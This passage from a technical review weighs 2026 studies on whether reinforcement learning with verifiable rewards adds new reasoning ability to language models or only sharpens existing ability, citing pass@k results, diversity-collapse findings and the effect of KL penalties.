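Replies disagree about how widely the limit applies. *AGPO* (2026) accepts that this kind of training amplifies correct solutions the base model already has, and tries to keep the model from losing others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems the base model rarely solves, where training can settle on a wrong approach before sampling a correct one.

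*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a fall in the total number of solvable problems can hide gains. It tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable during training, while a growing number of others stopped being solvable. When training used only problems on which all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training on problems the model already solved more often could produce larger declines. This is good evidence that RLVR can add solutions, and that practicing easy problems for too long can remove them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can go beyond the base model's abilities, using a curriculum.

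More recently, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found no narrowing when they followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*. On GSM8K, pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent and pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. They still conclude that training mainly helps the model use abilities it already had, partly because its internal detection of reasoning mistakes didn't improve. The high initial pass@256 supports this for most problems, but it can't show that the model could already solve the additional 2.4 percent.

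The two sides partly disagree about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70 percent of the time, it succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95 percent, it succeeds more than a third of the time. The base model could already do each step, but the complete solution is new for anyone who can make only a few dozen attempts.

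A KL penalty needn't prevent this kind of progress, since the table at the start of this section shows that a weak penalty still allows answers far rarer than one in 1,250. But Yue and colleagues found a drop in performance that the formula doesn't predict. When they added a penalty with β = 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower than without it, so a designer who measured only first-attempt accuracy would have missed the drop. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a penalty removes rare solutions, though it tested only one penalty strength.
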